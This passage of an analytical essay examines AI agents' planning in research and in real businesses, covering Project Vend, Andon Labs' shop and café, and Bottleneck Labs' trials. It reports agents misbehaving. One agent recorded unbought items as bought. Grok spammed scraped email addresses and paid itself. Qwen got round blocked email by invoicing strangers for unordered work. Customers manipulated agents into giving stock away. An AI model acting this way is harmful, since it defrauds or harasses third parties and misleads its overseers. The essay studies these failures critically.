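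Those ratios rest partly on projections, because he estimates the benchmark horizons of current models from a general index of capability. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the four hours charted for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, which would shrink four hours to 24 minutes. But OpenAI's staff were using newer models than Mythos Preview, so a fair comparison would probably show a larger gap. Naam seems right that a benchmark horizon is a poor forecast of what an agent can do unaided in a working laboratory, though the size of the error is uncertain.

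### Which plan is worth pursuing

Deciding to change a plan that isn't working falls between following a plan and choosing a research question. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategic reasoning. In its scheme, tactical reasoning means working out how to do the current step, while strategic reasoning means reviewing everything done so far and deciding whether to continue, revise the remaining steps or stop.

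An agent can abandon a plan too early or keep it too long. It should keep the plan and adjust its search terms if a search finds nothing because the terms were too narrow, but look for another data source if the one it was using has shut down permanently. Wan and colleagues report that single agents were good at persisting but bad at noticing when a plan could not work. Ordinary teams of agents changed plans more readily, but also gave up on plans that were working.

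COMPASS adds a second agent that watches the first and a third that keeps the first agent's notes short. Wan and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take a lot of searching to answer. A plain agent answered 16.8% correctly. Giving it tools to review its reasoning and manage its notes raised that to 29.8%, and moving those jobs to separate agents raised it to 35.4%, so most of the gain came from the tools.

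Models seem weakest at deciding whether a research question is worth the months it will take. BrowseComp does not test this, because it gives models questions that have known answers. In one new task in METR's November update, models designed tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

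OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit. In a company survey of 101 of them, reported by iXBT, they still rated themselves above the models at picking promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions were on the teams that handle the first stage of training, where some had worked out solutions jointly with an agent and one person said it had suggested important ideas. The researchers may have overstated their own share of the credit. One specialist was confident of choosing better than the models today but not at all sure that this would last.

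Because their labour is cheap, agents might make up for poor choices of idea by trying more of them. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a worthwhile idea one time in four, and an agent only one time in twenty. If the agent tries six ideas, the chance that at least one is worthwhile is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶), slightly better than the researcher's 25% chance with a single try. These rates are invented, but OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher each day, up from 0.5, so they have time for extra attempts.

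This only works if someone can tell which of the six candidates succeeded. In some research, people can tell from a measurement, such as the error rate of a model trained with a new method, and the main obstacle is the cost of running the experiments. But deciding whether a new safety test measures anything worth measuring takes judgment. People would have to judge all six candidates themselves, because models have done badly at this task.

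Better execution may speed up research substantially even while people choose the direction. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant rather than by working fully autonomously.

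Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

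## Real shops and start-ups run by AI agents

Running a real shop takes all four kinds of planning at once. The agent has to fit its stock to the premises, predict what customers and staff will do, place the next order and still be able to pay the rent in a year. It also learns less from its accounts than a programmer learns from a test suite, because the accounts show that the shop is losing money but not which decision caused the loss.

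### A fridge in Anthropic's lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, describes an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, set up the shop with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

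Claudius was good at finding products, and quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After a light-hearted request for a tungsten cube led other people to ask for them, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

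Comparing a price with a cost takes one step, so a longer planning horizon wouldn't have prevented these mistakes. The discounts did more lasting damage. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off, and they made up about 99% of its customers. Suppose an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, or $7.50 with the discount. If 99 of 100 buyers get the discount, the shop loses $47.50 instead of making $200. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

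Customers also talked the agent into individual discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. In Vending-Bench, a formula determines what customers buy, so they can't ask for discounts.

### What each change achieved

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, and had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the setup throughout, so the profit figures can't show how much any single change contributed.

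| Change | What followed | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | More reliable sourcing, pricing and sales | Weak, because tools and instructions changed too |
| Inventory list with the cost of each item | Lower risk of selling at a loss | No separate figures |
| Customer records, web browser, payment links | Claudius could compare suppliers and collect payment before ordering | No separate figures |
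| Compulsory checks before quoting a price or delivery date | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits | Anthropic's judgment that this was among the most effective changes |
| A "CEO" agent | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits | Counts, but other changes overlapped |
| A second agent for custom clothing and gifts | Many profitable products | Sales figures, though this was also a new line of business |

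The compulsory checks work like the preconditions in a formal puzzle. Claudius could quote a price only after researching the product. People had written that rule because they foresaw the loss a careless quote would cause, so Claudius didn't have to foresee it. People also helped with the tungsten cubes, which became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

Some of the improvement came from the customers. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts whatever the CEO did.

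### Why a second agent above the first helped little

The CEO agent, called Seymour Cash, set goals such as selling 100 items in a week. It told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could go below a 50% margin. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

Fewer discounts also don't necessarily save money if refunds replace them. Suppose every item sells for $10, and the shop gives 40 discounts of 25% and five full refunds a month, which cost it $150. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives eight discounts and 15 refunds, which cost it $170. The starting numbers are invented, but the example shows how the shop could look stricter while giving away more. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO.

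Its explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots. One customer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash praised the idea, and the two agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

But a shared model can't be the whole explanation. The reviewing agents in the Bun port also shared a model with the agents they checked, yet they caught real bugs. They worked independently and had a compiler and tests to rely on. Cash got its reports from Claudius in a chat channel where the two agents encouraged each other, sometimes all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash had no comparable way to check whether a customer deserved a refund.

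Cash wasn't reliable with numbers either. In one message, it gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

The clothing agent was more useful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job. It took work away from Claudius, which could then concentrate on food and drinks.

### The Wall Street Journal's trial

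Anthropic next let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) adds that this happened quickly.

The reporters were trying to break the system, while ordinary office workers want the machine to stay stocked, so the trial is poor evidence of how much money such a shop would lose in normal use. It is better evidence that the agent's defences were weak and that its profits at Anthropic depended partly on customers no longer attacking it.

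A later agent was harder to trick. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to fool an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel paper. However, it lost track of several orders when dozens came in at once, and it recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

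Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that the machine in Anthropic's office now runs so well that he doubts people could do much better, but he gave no figures. Andon Labs has since begun offering its software to other businesses.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026 with an agent called Luna in charge. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) says Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says Luna was using Claude Fable 5 in July, so Andon Labs has probably changed the model at least once.

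The work divides roughly like this:

| Luna | People |
|---|---|
| Chooses the brand, stock, prices and opening hours | Signed the lease and obtained permits |
| Advertises jobs, interviews candidates and chooses staff | Employ the staff formally and guarantee their pay |
| Plans shifts and deals with suppliers | Greet customers, restock shelves and watch the shop |
| Takes customers' orders by telephone | Review dismissals and carry them out |
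| Finds painters and builders and instructs them | Do the painting and building |

According to *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published in the agent's own name, Andon Market's agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. A clerk described the job to IEEE Spectrum as "almost like I'm running the store", as quoted by Slashdot. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the number of decisions an agent makes doesn't show how much the shop depends on them.

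Luna's early mistakes included ordering too many scented candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Luna also failed to schedule any staff, so the shop closed for three days.

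### Where the money went

After five months, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote however that AI costs far exceeded revenue.

These figures probably leave out some costs. If the takings went back into the budget, Luna spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 and AI to $20,000, which leaves about $2,500 for wages, stock, furniture and painting. That is far too little, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these costs separately, and the true loss is probably well above $40,000.

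Luna calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. That looks too low. Rent comes to $250 a day and AI to about $130. One clerk working eight hours at, say, $20 an hour adds $160, for a total of $540 before the cost of stock.

Actual sales averaged about $130 a day, so the shop couldn't have covered its rent even with free AI and unpaid staff. Small improvements in scheduling or ordering would not have closed that gap. The shop needed much more popular goods or cheaper premises. Luna chose the goods, but Andon Labs chose the premises. etailment also found Luna charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

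### Late staff and a lost handbook

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened but had since lost track of it. According to Stan, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable.

The employee had also gone out to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission. Luna was slow to act on months of evidence about this worker. It then hastily recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

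Luna had another lapse in July. An employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, then running on Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway. Fable 5's success on CEO-Bench didn't show how it would handle this situation, because that simulation has no individual employees who turn up late.

The lateness probably cost little directly. If the shop opens for eight hours and takes $130 a day, 91 minutes of sales come to about $25. The damage to its reputation could be greater, since customers who find a shop closed may not come back, but something else must be the main reason for the losses.

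Luna's leniency had benefits too. A clerk praised its flexibility about time off. According to etailment, Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Etailment also reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

### The café that stopped buying fresh food

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Its agent, Mona, chose the coffee beans, set menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for permits, according to Business Today (2026). Human baristas make and serve everything. In its first few weeks the café took in more than $5,700, but its expenses used up much of a starting budget of more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. Much of the spending went on set-up costs.

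Mona handled paperwork better than food. According to PC Gamer, it arranged utilities and permits efficiently, but it sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, so on some days the café had no sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

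Mona's most damaging decision was to stop ordering pastries and other fresh food. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a Vietnamese article based on a visit in November, it did this in the summer after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some of them saying they wouldn't return.

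A café that never throws food away is probably ordering too little. Suppose a bun costs $1.50 and sells for $4. An extra bun is worth ordering whenever its chance of selling is above 1.50/4, or 37.5%, so the best order will often leave some unsold. If the café buys ten and sells six, it wastes 40% and still makes $9. If it buys none, it wastes nothing but misses out on the $9 and on the coffee sales to those customers.

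The accounts show waste but not the customers who walk out, so a greedy policy takes the visible saving, as with the cut to customer support in CEO-Bench. Andon Labs has since moved Mona from Google's Gemini to an OpenAI model, but the display case was still empty in November.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by then the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the AI often cost at least as much as the café took in that day. In its first few weeks, the café had averaged roughly $300 a day. Assuming $8 a purchase, which is a guess, ten purchases would bring in $80. The missing food probably explains part of the decline, and the novelty wearing off may also have contributed.

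### An app, 24 hours and no sales

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, a live iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. The agent had $350, a computer, an email address and an instruction to grow the business as much as possible. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that GutCheck finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

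The agent began sensibly by checking the app's cash, users and subscriptions, and decided that finding customers mattered more than improving the code. It spent most of the day trying to reach them, but Reddit and another site blocked it, and it couldn't log in properly to two advertising services. One of its better ideas was to ask the founder of a patient support group for permission to mention the app in the group's forum. He agreed, and when the forum's bot detector stopped the agent, he posted the message himself.

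Later it paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app, so it was paying for its own sales. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. With five new users that day, no price was in place long enough to show whether it worked. Making the app free may have suited an instruction to "grow", but it ruled out income from later users.

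The trial's full title gives the loss as $447. The agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so the rest is presumably the cost of running the model.

### Seven agents with $300 each

The second trial ran for 72 hours, and its results came out in September. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the models together spent about $360 of their $2,100 and attracted 11 genuine visitors. The only sale was a $5 payment that Grok 4.5 made to itself.

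Grok collected email addresses from an online forum for job seekers and offered them a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 sold checks of public software projects. When email services blocked its messages, it used the payment company Stripe, which sends invoices by email, to bill 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

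Most of the others spent much of their time idle because they had told the software to wait. Muse, from Meta, waited for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting can be reasonable after sending an offer, but this was over half of the available time. GPT-4o mini behaved similarly in the first Vending-Bench.

### Whether a person could have earned anything

Both trials are small, and no independent reviewer has checked them, although Bottleneck Labs has published the full records of the second. Neither compares the agents with people. A person could often earn something in three days by doing a job for a former client or a neighbour, but mostly because of their contacts and reputation. Someone with only $300, a new email address and no contacts might well earn nothing either.

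The number of visitors supports this. If 2% of visitors to a new website buy something, the chance of at least one sale from 11 visitors is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, so even a good product would probably have sold nothing. The agents also had to get past bot detectors, which a person could do easily. Covering their costs would have been harder still, since the models used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each.

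A fairer comparison would give several people the same money, accounts and restrictions, and run for a few months. Three days is too short to test strategic planning, because an investment that pays off in the second week counts as a loss. The invoices and the long sleeps are more informative than the missing revenue, because a person with no customers could still have avoided them.

### Sorting the failures

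Some of the failures fit one kind of planning better than the others, though several overlap:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tactical | Quoting for cubes before checking their cost, ignoring the $100 offer, forgetting the bread order |
| Strategic | Bringing back the discounts, ending fresh food, changing the app's price too fast to learn from it |
| Physical | Buying eggs without a stove, asking the only clerk on the shop floor to check something in the back |
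| Social | Expecting strangers to pay for unordered work, waiting months for a late employee to improve |
| Not planning | Misperception, false memories, missing legal knowledge, broken tools |

People did all the lifting and carrying, so the physical failures didn't involve the motion planning that makes robots difficult. The agents mostly lacked an accurate picture of the room. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. This was an error of perception, because the plan would have been fine if there had been a coaster. Luna made another perception error when a customer ordered an Olipop, a brand of soda, and it replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

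Claudius also had false beliefs that no plan could have corrected. For a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. On 1 April 2025 it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The onion contract came from ignorance of a law. In the app trial, a faulty card service kept the agent from paying with a virtual card, and the web browser used up the computer's memory, which froze the computer for three hours. The agent could have monitored memory use, but Bottleneck Labs admits that it hadn't tested the card service properly.

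Luna's lost handbook was a failure of memory. Luna acted on its attendance rules once it looked for them, so a monthly reminder to check them might have been enough. The agents in the YC-Bench start-up, by contrast, broke rules they could see.

It is less clear whether Claudius gave away discounts because it planned badly. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led the models to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. In that case, Claudius might have predicted the loss correctly and still agreed to the discount. Researchers could test this by asking the agent to estimate what a discount will cost over the next month before it answers the customer. A wrong estimate would point to poor planning. If the estimate is right and the agent gives the discount anyway, better planning wouldn't help, because the agent is putting the customer ahead of profit.

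The same question applies to Qwen's invoices. The plan succeeded in getting around a blocked email account, since the bills were sent. Qwen considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. It misjudged how strangers would react, which is a failure of social planning, but predicting their reactions better might only have led it to send more convincing bills.
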